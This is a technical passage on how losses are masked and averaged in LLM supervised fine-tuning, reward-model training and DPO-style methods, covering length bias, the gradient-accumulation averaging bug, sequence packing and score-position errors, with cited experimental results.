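Template tokens can make up a large part of a short example. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, a user printed the labels for a conversation and found that every token carried loss. Judging by the repeated IDs, 19 of the 61 tokens belong to the template, almost as many as the 21 in the answer. Most of the template tokens are easy to predict and probably have little effect on training.

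Four of the 19 look like an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, and these could matter more than the headers. If the software always inserts the empty block when the user wants a direct answer, the model never has to predict it. But if the model chooses whether to reason, loss on the empty block trains the model to skip reasoning.

According to a reply in the thread, training on the assistant header and masking it are both defensible, which seems right. Training on the header might help if the software doesn't supply it, because the model could then write the header itself and begin its reply.

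Published recipes differ on whether template tokens should carry loss. Instruction Modelling, as described earlier, excludes them. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* masks "control tokens" as well as user instructions, citing Shi and colleagues. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) puts loss on the formatting tags and end markers of good responses. In bad responses, only the tag that labels the response as unverified carries loss, so the model learns when to stop only from the good ones.

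None of these recipes comes with an experiment that isolates the effect of the template tokens. Shi and colleagues compared their method with response-only loss, but the two also differ in how they treat the prompt text. The Bielik report doesn't test its mask or specify whether control tokens include the end-of-turn marker. If they do, the model could still have learned to stop from other training stages, since the developers mixed the same instruction data into pretraining and later trained the model on preferences.

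The effect is probably largest for markers that the developer has just added to the vocabulary, as the Bielik team did for its chat template. The network uses a token's output vector to compute its logit, and a new token, unlike an established one, starts without a useful vector. If the new token never appears as a target, training can only make it less likely. This hardly matters for a user header, but a new end-of-turn marker needs loss for the model to learn to write it.

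## How are token losses averaged in fine-tuning, and what does that do to response length?

Most trainers divide the summed loss by the number of unmasked tokens, so masking some tokens gives the remaining ones more weight. In the conversation about the capital of France, whole-sequence loss covers thirteen tokens and response-only loss covers three. Masking the prompt therefore raises the weight on "Paris" from 1/13 to 1/3.

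Masking the prompt can raise the loss weight of response tokens by different factors in different examples. AdamW would largely cancel the change if the factor were the same in every example. Suppose two responses have 10 tokens each, one after a 10-token prompt and the other after a 990-token prompt, and the trainer averages the loss within each example. Under whole-sequence loss, a response token has a weight of 1/20 in the first example and 1/1,000 in the second. With the prompts masked, it has a weight of 1/10 in both. So an experiment that compares the two masks may also change how much each example counts.

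### Token mean, example mean and sum

Suppose a batch has $B$ examples, and example $i$ has $n_i$ unmasked tokens with a total loss of $S_i$. The three common losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{S_i}{n_i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i S_i$$

The token mean gives every token in the batch the same weight, and the example mean gives every example the same weight. The plain sum has no divisor. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, puts both means into one formula:

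$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha = \sum_i \frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the token mean, and setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the example mean. With $\alpha = 1/2$, each example's weight is proportional to the square root of its length.

The table applies these losses to a batch with one response of 10 tokens and one of 1,000.

| Loss | Weight of a token in the short response | Weight of a token in the long response | Long response's share |
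|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 0.00099 | 0.00099 | 99% |
| Square root | 0.0091 | 0.00091 | 91% |
| Example mean | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 50% |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 99% |

Under the example mean, a token in the short response counts 100 times as much as one in the long response. Under the token mean, the long response gets about 99% of the weight, but this overstates its influence because the gradients from its tokens partly cancel. If they pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would grow only with the square root of their number, and the long response's total gradient would be about 10 times as large as the short one's.

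### Why the example mean favours short answers

The length a model learns depends on how strongly training favours the end marker over continuing with another word. If the short and long responses begin with the same words, the example mean gives the end marker of the short one 100 times the weight of the word at the same position in the long one.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a single prompt with many possible responses. Let $p(y)$ be the frequency of response $y$ in the training data and $n(y)$ its length, including the end marker. A sufficiently flexible model trained with equal weight on every token would reproduce $p(y)$. The example mean divides each response's log-probability by its length, so the same model would instead learn

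$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)/n(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')/n(y')}$$

If half the training responses have 10 tokens and half have 1,000, a model that matches the data writes short responses half the time and averages 505 tokens per response. Under the example mean, it would write short responses 99% of the time and average about 20 tokens. In general, the example mean lowers the average length from the arithmetic mean of the training lengths to their harmonic mean.

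*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025), a paper on training models with their own outputs, derives the same pressure towards short responses in a simpler case. A response has one token with probability $p$ and two tokens otherwise. The model already has these probabilities right, so the expected gradient should be zero. Dividing each response's loss by its length makes the expected push towards the one-token response $p(1-p)/2$, which is positive unless the outcome is certain. Dividing by a fixed number instead changes only the scale of the gradient.

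The token mean can have a milder version of this bias, because its divisor also depends on which responses are in the batch. A short response tends to be in a batch with fewer tokens, so its tokens get slightly more weight. In the example with responses of 10 and 1,000 tokens, a model trained with token means over random groups of four would write the short response 89% of the time. With groups of 32, that falls to 52%, close to the true share of 50%.

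These figures assume that the prompt gives no clue to the right length. Usually it does, since defining a word takes less text than writing an essay, and a flexible model can learn both lengths however they are weighted. The averaging then mainly affects how well the model learns each task in limited training. The bias towards short answers should be strongest for open-ended requests that have both short and long answers in the training data.

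### What experiments show about length

*Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) comes closest to a direct test. It trains one model to write text and to produce embeddings, the numerical summaries of texts that search systems use. For the writing task, the trainer divides each batch of 256 examples into groups, averages the token losses within each group, and then averages the group means with equal weight.

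| Grouping | AlpacaEval win rate | Median answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 groups of 32 examples | 74.7% | 941 |
| 64 groups of 4 examples | 67.6% | 865 |

Smaller groups bring the loss closer to an example mean, and the answers became 8% shorter, as expected from the calculation. The paper concludes that a token mean over many examples is critical for keeping answers long, and links the lower win rate to the shorter answers. That is plausible, since judge models give long answers higher scores, but for the same reason the seven-point drop may not reflect a real loss of quality. The comparison apparently used only one run of each setting.

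*LongWriter* (2024), which trains models to write texts of 10,000 words or more, uses the token mean. It reports that the example mean gave worse results on tasks with long outputs, but gives no scores for this comparison. The training set had about 6,000 long responses and 180,000 ordinary ones, so the long responses would get about 3% of the weight under an example mean.

Other developers worry more about long examples dominating the loss. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the model, describes two stages of SFT, the first using a token mean and the second using an example mean to reduce the dominance of long outputs. *Youtu-VL 2.0* uses the token mean for shorter contexts and the square-root weighting when sequences reach 256,000 tokens, for much the same reason. By the argument above, both changes should also make answers somewhat shorter when the prompt leaves the length open,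 though this is inferred from the formulas rather than measured.

In reinforcement learning, dividing by length can have the opposite effect, because it also weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a common default in reinforcement learning favours longer answers whether or not they are right.

### The gradient-accumulation error

For several years, many developers who thought they were using a token mean were using something closer to an example mean. The cause was gradient accumulation, which makes it possible to train with large batches on limited memory. The trainer splits a batch into mini-batches, processes them one at a time, and adds up their gradients before updating the model once. This should give the same update as processing the whole batch together.

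It didn't, because trainers took the token mean within each mini-batch and then averaged those means. With $G$ mini-batches, where mini-batch $k$ has $N_k$ unmasked tokens and a total loss of $T_k$, the two calculations are

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \frac{T_k}{N_k}}_{\text{what trainers computed}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{\sum_k T_k}{\sum_k N_k}}_{\text{the token mean}}$$

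Averaging the loss within each mini-batch and then across mini-batches matches averaging over all tokens at once only in special cases, such as when every mini-batch has the same number of unmasked tokens. If responses of 10 and 1,000 tokens are in one mini-batch, the short one gets about 1% of the weight. If a developer with less memory puts them in separate mini-batches, it gets 50%. A setting that should affect only memory and speed therefore changes what the model learns. Lambert notes that gradient accumulation can also flip the balance between short and long sequences in reinforcement learning.

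In *Bugs in LLM Training* (15 October 2024), Daniel and Michael Han, who make the fine-tuning library Unsloth, trained with an effective batch of 16 examples, split in various ways. The training loss was higher when the batch was in more pieces. When they removed the divisor from the loss, the curves matched, which showed that the divisor was the main problem, not the rounding errors many people had blamed. They report that one developer had found the problem in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024.

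They also give a proof that accumulation always raises the reported loss, but the proof assumes that every example has the same total loss, so shorter examples have a higher loss per token. In general, the reported loss is too high if mini-batches with fewer tokens have a higher average loss, and too low if they have a lower one. Even when the two calculations give the same loss, their gradients usually differ.

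The fix is to count the unmasked tokens in all the mini-batches first, then add up the token losses and divide once by that count. Hugging Face worked with the Hans to correct its own trainer, and they announced the correction two days later. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, the current manual page, describes the corrected behaviour. If a developer writes a custom loss function that doesn't use the token count supplied by the trainer, the trainer still divides by the number of mini-batches.

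The same error occurs when several devices each average the loss over their own share of the batch. Hugging Face's fine-tuning trainer now counts tokens across all devices by default.

### How much did the error matter?

To measure the effect on the model's weights, the Hans trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers often train instead of the full model. They compared each adapter trained on a batch split into mini-batches with one trained on the undivided batch. The distance between the two grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of mini-batches rose. Rounding alone produced a distance of 0.0068. This confirms that the error changed the model but doesn't show whether it made the model worse.

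Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on benchmark scores in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 maths problems with worked solutions, using the OpenRLHF library. OpenRLHF had the averaging error and was also affected by a separate fault in DeepSpeed, the software that managed memory. That fault discarded the gradients from every mini-batch except the first. The table gives the average score over six benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

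| Version of the software | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both faults | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| DeepSpeed corrected | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 ± 0.2 |

Correcting the average added 0.8 points in one comparison and 0.6 in the other. The second gain is more convincing because those runs varied less, but three runs per version are few for an effect this small. Discarding most of the gradients lowered the score by about five points. The averaging error also made the logged loss fluctuate more from step to step.

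All the responses in this dataset are worked solutions of at most 8,192 tokens. The error would probably matter more in data that mixes very short answers with long ones, because token counts would vary more between mini-batches. It would also matter more with only one or two examples per mini-batch. In both cases it should also shorten answers, but these experiments compared losses, weights and benchmark scores, and did not compare answer lengths before and after the fix.

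Limozin and colleagues trace the error to code written for pretraining, where every sequence is full and every token carries loss, so all mini-batches have the same number of loss-carrying tokens. With response-only loss, that number can differ between mini-batches even if the sequences are equally long. The library verl corrected its average in November 2025, but OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory had not done so when the paper appeared in April 2026.

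### Packing several examples into one sequence

Packing joins several training examples end to end to fill a fixed-length sequence. This avoids wasting computation on padding and keeps processors from waiting for the one with the longest example. The software has to stop each example from attending to its neighbours.

If the trainer averages within each packed sequence and then across sequences, the accumulation error returns in another form. Suppose one sequence holds a single long document followed by a 200-token answer, and another holds twelve short conversations, each with a 200-token answer. Each sequence gets half the weight, so the answer about the document gets 50% of the total and each of the others gets about 4%. That answer counts twelve times as much as any other because its document is long, even though the document is masked. Since all thirteen answers are the same length,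 the token mean and the example mean would both weight them equally.

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *LongAlign*, found this bias while training models to answer questions about documents of up to 64,000 tokens. With $M$ examples in $K$ packed sequences, they multiply the total loss of example $i$ by

$$\frac{K}{n_i M}$$

and then add up the losses within each sequence instead of averaging them. When the trainer averages over the $K$ sequences, the $K$ cancels and the result is the example mean. The idea wasn't entirely new. Code in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) already separates the losses of packed examples, averages each one over its own predicted tokens and divides the total by the number of examples.

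Bai and colleagues tested the correction on LongBench-Chat, which has 50 questions about long texts. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Training method | ChatGLM3-6B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No packing | 5.87 | 5.95 |
| No packing, batches sorted by length | 5.40 | 6.38 |
| Packing | 5.76 | 5.89 |
| Packing with the correction | 6.21 | 6.10 |

The correction raised the scores by 8% and 4%, both less than the "10%" in the paper's introduction. On the other tests, the changes were small and went in both directions. Sorting the batches by length lowered one model's score by about half a point and raised the other's by about as much, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance.

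The row without packing also gives some idea of the noise. Those runs had a batch of eight on eight processors, so each processor probably averaged the token losses of one example at a time, which is already an example mean. If so, the first and last rows use the same weighting and still differ by 0.34 and 0.15 points, not much less than the correction's gains of 0.45 and 0.21.

*LongAlign* also has no run with packing and a true token mean, so its results can't show whether examples should count equally or in proportion to their length. *LongWriter* adopted the same packing method but replaced the equal weights with a token mean. Each choice suits the paper's data, because *LongAlign* has long documents in its prompts, while *LongWriter* has long responses.

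### Summed losses

Summing the token losses instead of averaging them removes the accumulation error, because the sum is the same however the trainer splits the batch. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented chat models, uses this method. The team had noticed that models trained with its own software performed worse than those trained in other settings, such as on Google's TPU chips, and traced most of the gap to the averaging.

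The team fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on an earlier dataset with different losses and learning rates, and got the best average score from a summed loss with a learning rate of 0.000005. They also report that weighting all tokens equally generally worked better on their early data mixtures. Differences between single runs call for some caution, because the 70-billion-parameter model's average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across three random seeds with the final recipe. The 8-billion-parameter model varied less, from 59.8 to 60.1 across five seeds.

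A batch may contain tens of thousands of unmasked tokens, so the summed loss can be that many times larger than the mean. AdamW cancels constant scaling of the loss, so the learning rate has to shrink by far less. The team's best learning rate is only a quarter of the 0.00002 that Hugging Face's trainer uses by default.

A sum still differs from a token mean in that it weights tokens equally across batches. The token mean gives a batch of 20 tokens the same weight as a batch of 1,010, so each token in the smaller batch counts about 50 times as much. AdamW preserves some of this difference because it rescales gradients by a running average over many batches.

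A cap on gradient size can undo the equal weight per token that summing the losses gives. By default, Hugging Face's trainer scales down any gradient with a norm above 1. A summed gradient will almost always exceed that, so the cap shrinks every batch's gradient to the same size, and batches with more tokens no longer count for more. A developer who switches to a sum needs to raise or remove the cap to keep the weights equal.

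### Scaling the learning rate by the number of tokens

The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* leaves the loss alone and adjusts the learning rate at each step. If $T$ is the number of tokens in the current batch and $T_0$ a baseline, the learning rate is

$$\eta_T = \eta \sqrt{\frac{T}{T_0}}$$

A batch with four times as many tokens therefore gets twice the learning rate. With a token mean, each token in the larger batch would otherwise count a quarter as much as one in the smaller batch, and the adjustment raises that to a half. The result lies between equal weight per batch and equal weight per token. The square-root weighting in *Youtu-VL 2.0* similarly falls between equal weight per example and equal weight per token. The loss formula in the Bielik report is a sum, but the developers also cap the gradient at 1, so the outcome is probably similar.

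Adjusting the learning rate can only partly achieve the stated aim of giving each instruction a consistent influence. The rate applies to the whole batch, so in a batch with responses of 10 and 1,000 tokens, the long one still has 99% of the token weight. The Bielik team also packed its examples and used 128 sequences per batch, which should keep the token count fairly steady across batches, so the learning rate may have changed very little. The method would have more effect with small, unpacked batches, where token counts vary widely.

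## Which token carries the loss in a reward model?

The standard reward-model loss uses one score per response, whether the response has 10 tokens or 1,000, so length doesn't change an example's weight. The developer has to choose which token to read that score from, and a mistake there can go as unnoticed as a wrong loss mask in SFT.

### One score per response

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons. It gives each item a strength $p_i > 0$ and says that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Lambert writes each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, which gives

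$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

The pairwise loss given earlier is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31.

The score comes from the last non-padding token, usually an end marker, and gradient reaches the other tokens only through attention. The gradient of the loss is $-(1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r))$ with respect to $r_c$ and $1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ with respect to $r_r$.

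Training the whole network, rather than only the scoring layers, usually makes a reward model much more accurate. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches on 400,000 comparisons. The fully trained model picked the preferred response in 72.1% of held-out pairs, compared with 63.8% for the model with a frozen network and trained scoring layers. With only 8,000 comparisons, the frozen network did better on one of two unfamiliar test sets.

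The prompt needs no mask because the model doesn't have to predict it. Even a pairwise loss on prompt tokens would have no effect on training. Both sequences begin with the same prompt, and attention is causal, so their scores are identical at every prompt position. The loss there would stay at $\log 2$, about 0.69, and the two gradients would cancel.

Prompts with more ranked responses can still outweigh others. If annotators rank nine responses to one prompt and four to another, the first supplies 36 pairs and the second only 6. According to Lambert, the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, corrected for this by averaging the loss over all pairs from the same prompt.

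### Reading the score at the wrong position

Software has to find the last real token in a padded sequence. Lambert's code and *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, count the ones in the attention mask. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* finds the first padding token and steps back one position. The table shows the position where each method reads the score.

| Padding | Counting real tokens | Finding the first padding token |
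|---|---|---|
| On the right, with its own token | End marker | End marker |
| On the right, same token as the end marker | End marker | Token before the first end marker |
| On the left | Too early, often in the prompt | Last position, by luck |

The middle row shows the reward-model version of the padding error in SFT. If every turn in the chat template ends with the same marker, the first one comes at the end of the system text or the user's message. The score then comes from the prompt, so both responses get the same score and the loss stays at 0.69. If the prompt has no end markers, the score comes from the last word or punctuation mark of the response. This is less harmful, since that token can attend to the rest of the response and the model can learn to score there. Counting real tokens avoids the problem only if the attention mask doesn't treat every end marker as padding.

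A reward model trained at one position gives unreliable scores when read at another. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* shows the scores along a summary that ends "leave me alone?". Those last four tokens score −4.63, −3.93, −1.83 and 0.24, and the EOS token, the only position where the score was trained, gets 0.65. The paper reports that scores at other tokens were almost always negative across all the examples examined.

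The left-padding error in the table is harder to notice. If a sequence has $n$ real tokens and the batch is padded to length $L$, the counting rule selects real token number $2n - L$. For 200 real tokens padded to 300, that is the 100th token instead of the 200th. The longest sequence in each batch still gets the correct position, so the loss may fall somewhat and the run may just look mediocre.

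Developers often train the reward model with padding on the right and generate text with padding on the left. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* adjusts the attention mask to account for the difference. With this adjustment, its 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average scores differed by only about 0.0005 between the two layouts.

Truncating the end of an input removes the end marker, so the score comes from the middle of a sentence. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cuts overlong inputs in the middle instead, keeping the first 512 tokens and the last 3,584. This usually preserves the end marker, and if it is missing, the software uses the last valid token.

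The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when a model reaches the length limit without finishing. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* treats the score of such a response as undefined and substitutes −1, which is also meant to discourage rambling. This penalty works only if finished responses score above −1. In one of the guide's examples, the fine-tuned model's summary scores −3.4 and the human-written one −1.7, so a model writing at either level would score higher by never stopping. The constant should be lower than the scores of ordinary finished responses.

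The end marker seems to be a good place to read the score. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the last token can gather information from the whole response. Wang and colleagues tested this by training small scoring layers on a frozen network. Over four benchmarks and two model sizes, the state at the end-of-turn marker averaged 66.5%, the mean state over the response tokens 64.9%, and both together 67.0%. But they had first trained the network as an ordinary reward model. If that model read its score at the end, as is standard, the comparison was biased towards the end marker.

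### Scores at every token

When only the last token carries the loss, a reward model's scores at earlier tokens are close to meaningless. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) examined the scores of standard reward models halfway through each response. The preferred response had the higher score only 48% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) tested an early alternative, putting loss on every token of the response. It trained verifiers, models that judge whether a solution is correct, on 100 GPT-3 solutions to each training problem, each labelled correct or incorrect by its final answer. A verifier trained to predict that label after every token learned more slowly than one that made a single prediction at the end, but it finished ahead, while the other soon overfitted.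 With dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, the end-only verifier reached a similar level, so much of the benefit of the extra predictions seems to be protection against overfitting.

Lambert gives a later form of this loss. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability at token $t$ that the answer will be correct, and $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the loss on a response of $T$ tokens is

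$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[z \log p_t + (1-z)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

The ideal $p_t$ is the share of solutions beginning with the tokens up to and including $t$ that end correctly, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that token $t$ is a mistake.

Cobbe and colleagues and Lambert both mask the prompt, which does affect training here. Loss on the question would train the model to predict how often solutions to it succeed, which doesn't help it compare two solutions to the same problem. As in SFT, there is also a choice of how to average the loss. Lambert's formula gives each response equal weight, but the accompanying code averages over all response tokens in the batch, so longer solutions count for more. The labels need no one-token shift because the score at each position describes the text up to and including that token, so reusing SFT code that shifts them would misalign them by one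 position.

Nikulkov instead keeps the pairwise loss and adds two penalties. Let $s_k$ be the score at token $k$, with $s_T$ the final score. For each response, the added loss is

$$0.01\sum_{k<T}(s_k - \bar{s}_T)^2 + 0.1\sum_{k<T}(s_k - \bar{s}_{k+1})^2$$

The first term pulls each score towards the final one, and the second pulls each score towards the one after it. A bar marks a target that receives no gradient, so the penalties don't pull the final score towards the untrained earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, without and with the penalties.

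| Base model | At the last token | Halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 → 84.2 | 48.0 → 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 → 86.5 | 52.3 → 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 89.7 | 50.4 → 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 → 90.4 | 52.0 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 → 93.6 | 60.1 → 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 → 93.6 | 60.1 → 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 → 92.5 | 51.1 → 84.7 |

The extra loss barely changes the accuracy of the final score, so it is useful for the partial scores. Some of the halfway accuracy could come from length, since half of a longer response is also longer. But the partial scores seem to track content too. When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number. The penalties need small weights. With the first penalty alone, raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the Llama model's final accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3%.

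Partial scores are useful in PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that normally trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. Nikulkov used one frozen reward model both to score finished responses and to make these predictions, which cut peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19%. In a variant that trained a small adapter for the predictions, response quality, as rated by a judge model, did not differ significantly from standard PPO.

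### Scores at the end of each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Training applies the loss only where a step ends, such as at a line break, and masks everything else. Every step therefore needs a label. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in maths solutions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Nikulkov's method, using labels only for final answers, scored 44.9. A model trained with step labels scored 78.3, but it was also nine times as large, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

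Step boundaries have to match token boundaries. A tokenizer may merge several characters, such as consecutive spaces, into one token, so splitting the text first and tokenizing the pieces can put the mask in the wrong place. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) avoids this by tracing each token back to its characters before marking where each sentence ends.

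If the developer needs one score for the whole response, how they combine the step scores can introduce a length preference. Multiplying probabilities favours short solutions, since ten steps at 0.99 give 0.90 and a hundred give 0.37. Adding positive scores favours long ones. A mean avoids both effects but can hide a single fatal error.

### Adding a language-modelling loss

A reward model can also keep its original next-token output and train on text alongside the scores. Cobbe and colleagues found that this improved their verifiers. They masked the question for both losses, so only solution tokens carried loss. According to Lambert, training on both text and scores did not become the default.

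Yang and colleagues returned to the idea because a new scoring layer starts with random weights, and training through it can damage what the network learned in pretraining. Their preferred loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\big[-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)\big] + \alpha\big[-\log\sigma(\beta \log \pi(y_c \mid x))\big]$$

Here $\pi(y_c \mid x)$ is the probability of the chosen response given the prompt. Prompt tokens carry no loss because the formula conditions on them. The tokens of the rejected response also carry no loss.

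By default, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The log-probability of a whole response is usually far below zero, where $-\log\sigma(z)$ is almost equal to $-z$, so the added term is close to an ordinary summed SFT loss with a weight of 0.001. When the researchers tried the plain SFT loss at that weight, it did about as well. Unlike the pairwise loss, this term grows with the length of the chosen response.

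On HHH-Alignment, a test set unlike the training data, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 79.8%, but the models compared also had different scoring layer designs. The table gives average scores on RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark, for models with the same simple scoring layer.

| Base model | Training comparisons | Pairwise loss only | With language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
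| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.2 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 |

The gains are larger with less data, which again suggests protection against overfitting. Replacing the chosen responses with general pretraining text worked almost as well on HHH-Alignment with 400,000 comparisons (79.2%), but less well with 40,000 (74.5% against 78.7%). So with plenty of data, most of the benefit seems to come from preserving the network's general ability to model language. Loss on the prompt might also preserve this ability, but neither study tested it.

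Yang and colleagues also used the reward models for PPO. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the model trained with the Gemma-based version of their method 68 times and the one trained with a standard reward model 27 times. They omitted the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, which makes flaws in a reward model easier to exploit.

### Why do reward models favour long responses?

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models often give long responses high scores whether or not they are more helpful. The pairwise loss does not itself favor length. If longer responses won half of all comparisons at every level of quality, a model couldn't reduce its loss by using length to score responses.

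But preference data is skewed towards longer responses. In the summarisation data used by *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the median length is 32 tokens for chosen summaries and 30 for rejected ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds a consistent but modest skew in human preferences. If the longer response won 55% of the time, a model that used only length would minimise its loss by scoring the longer response $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20, higher. That gap is small, but reinforcement learning can keep lengthening responses to raise the reward further. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight skew in the data.

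Some of the preference for longer responses is justified. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) finds that rejected texts are more often short, but points out that long-form tasks call for detail. *PIKA* (2025) examined a reward model's choices among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest response won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. *PIKA* reasonably concludes that length isn't the dominant factor, but these figures can't show how much of the correlation reflects better answers.

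Other tests try to separate length from quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) lengthens answers to school maths problems without changing whether they are correct. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects pairs in which people preferred the shorter response even though the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

Developers can also correct for length bias by changing the data or the loss. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the lengths in its training sample and adds a length penalty to the reward loss. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 experiment in which balancing the data lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. This result is expected if people sometimes want the extra length.

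The scoring position could also contribute to length preference. The state at the last token can encode its position in the text, so a model can easily learn to favor longer or shorter responses if the training data does. Truncation could create a stronger bias. If the software cuts off long responses and long responses win more often, a missing end marker predicts a win, and the model may learn to score unfinished text highly. None of these studies trained on the same comparisons with different scoring positions and then measured length preference, so the skew in the data is the better-supported explanation.

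## When do prompt masking and length averaging matter in direct preference methods?

In standard DPO, masking the prompt has no effect. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so its contribution cancels when the loss subtracts one side from the other. Several later methods average over tokens, score each response separately or add an SFT loss, and with any of these changes the prompt may no longer cancel. Averaging also changes how much long responses count relative to short ones. Several open models are now trained with it for that reason, although evidence that it improves DPO is limited.

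### Why the prompt cancels

The DPO loss depends only on $\Delta_c - \Delta_r$, the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Suppose a developer forgets to mask the prompt $x$, and let $\Delta_x = \log \pi_\theta(x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be its log-ratio. Each side then includes $\Delta_x$, and

$$(\Delta_x + \Delta_c) - (\Delta_x + \Delta_r) = \Delta_c - \Delta_r$$

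The gradient doesn't change either, because the prompt's gradient is added once and subtracted once. As in a reward model, causal attention makes the two copies of $\Delta_x$ equal, so they cancel. Dropout would make them differ by disabling different parts of the network for each sequence, but Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* turns dropout off by default.

DPO itself relies on a similar cancellation. Lambert derives the loss from an objective that maximises reward while penalising departure from the reference model. If $r$ is the reward and $\Delta^*$ is the log-ratio of response $y$ under the best possible model $\pi^*$, then

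$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big(\Delta^* + \log Z(x)\big)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards for the same prompt.

Any opening that the two responses share also cancels. If the chosen response is "The capital of France is Paris." and the rejected one is "The capital of France is Lyon.", only the tokens from the city name onwards receive gradient. The full stops don't cancel, because the model predicts one after "Paris" and the other after "Lyon". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is slightly wrong to list every response token as receiving gradient.

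Truncation can break the cancellation. Hugging Face's trainer keeps the first 1,024 tokens by default. If the prompt fills that limit, the two sequences are identical, so the loss is $\log 2$ and there is no gradient. An older option, which Hugging Face is removing, keeps the end of the sequence instead. A long response then pushes out more of the prompt than a short one, so the two responses no longer follow the same text.

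### Averaging brings the prompt back

Some methods divide each log-probability by the number of tokens. Let the prompt have $n_x$ tokens and a log-probability of $P$, and let the responses have $n_c$ and $n_r$ tokens. If the prompt isn't masked, it adds

$$P\left(\frac{1}{n_x + n_c} - \frac{1}{n_x + n_r}\right)$$

to the difference between the two scores. With a prompt of 100 tokens, responses of 50 and 150 tokens and $P = -200$, this is $-200\,(1/150 - 1/250)$, or about −0.53.

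The error would matter in SimPO, a method that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced as a simpler alternative to DPO. It drops the reference model and scores each response by its mean log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{n_c}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{n_r}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

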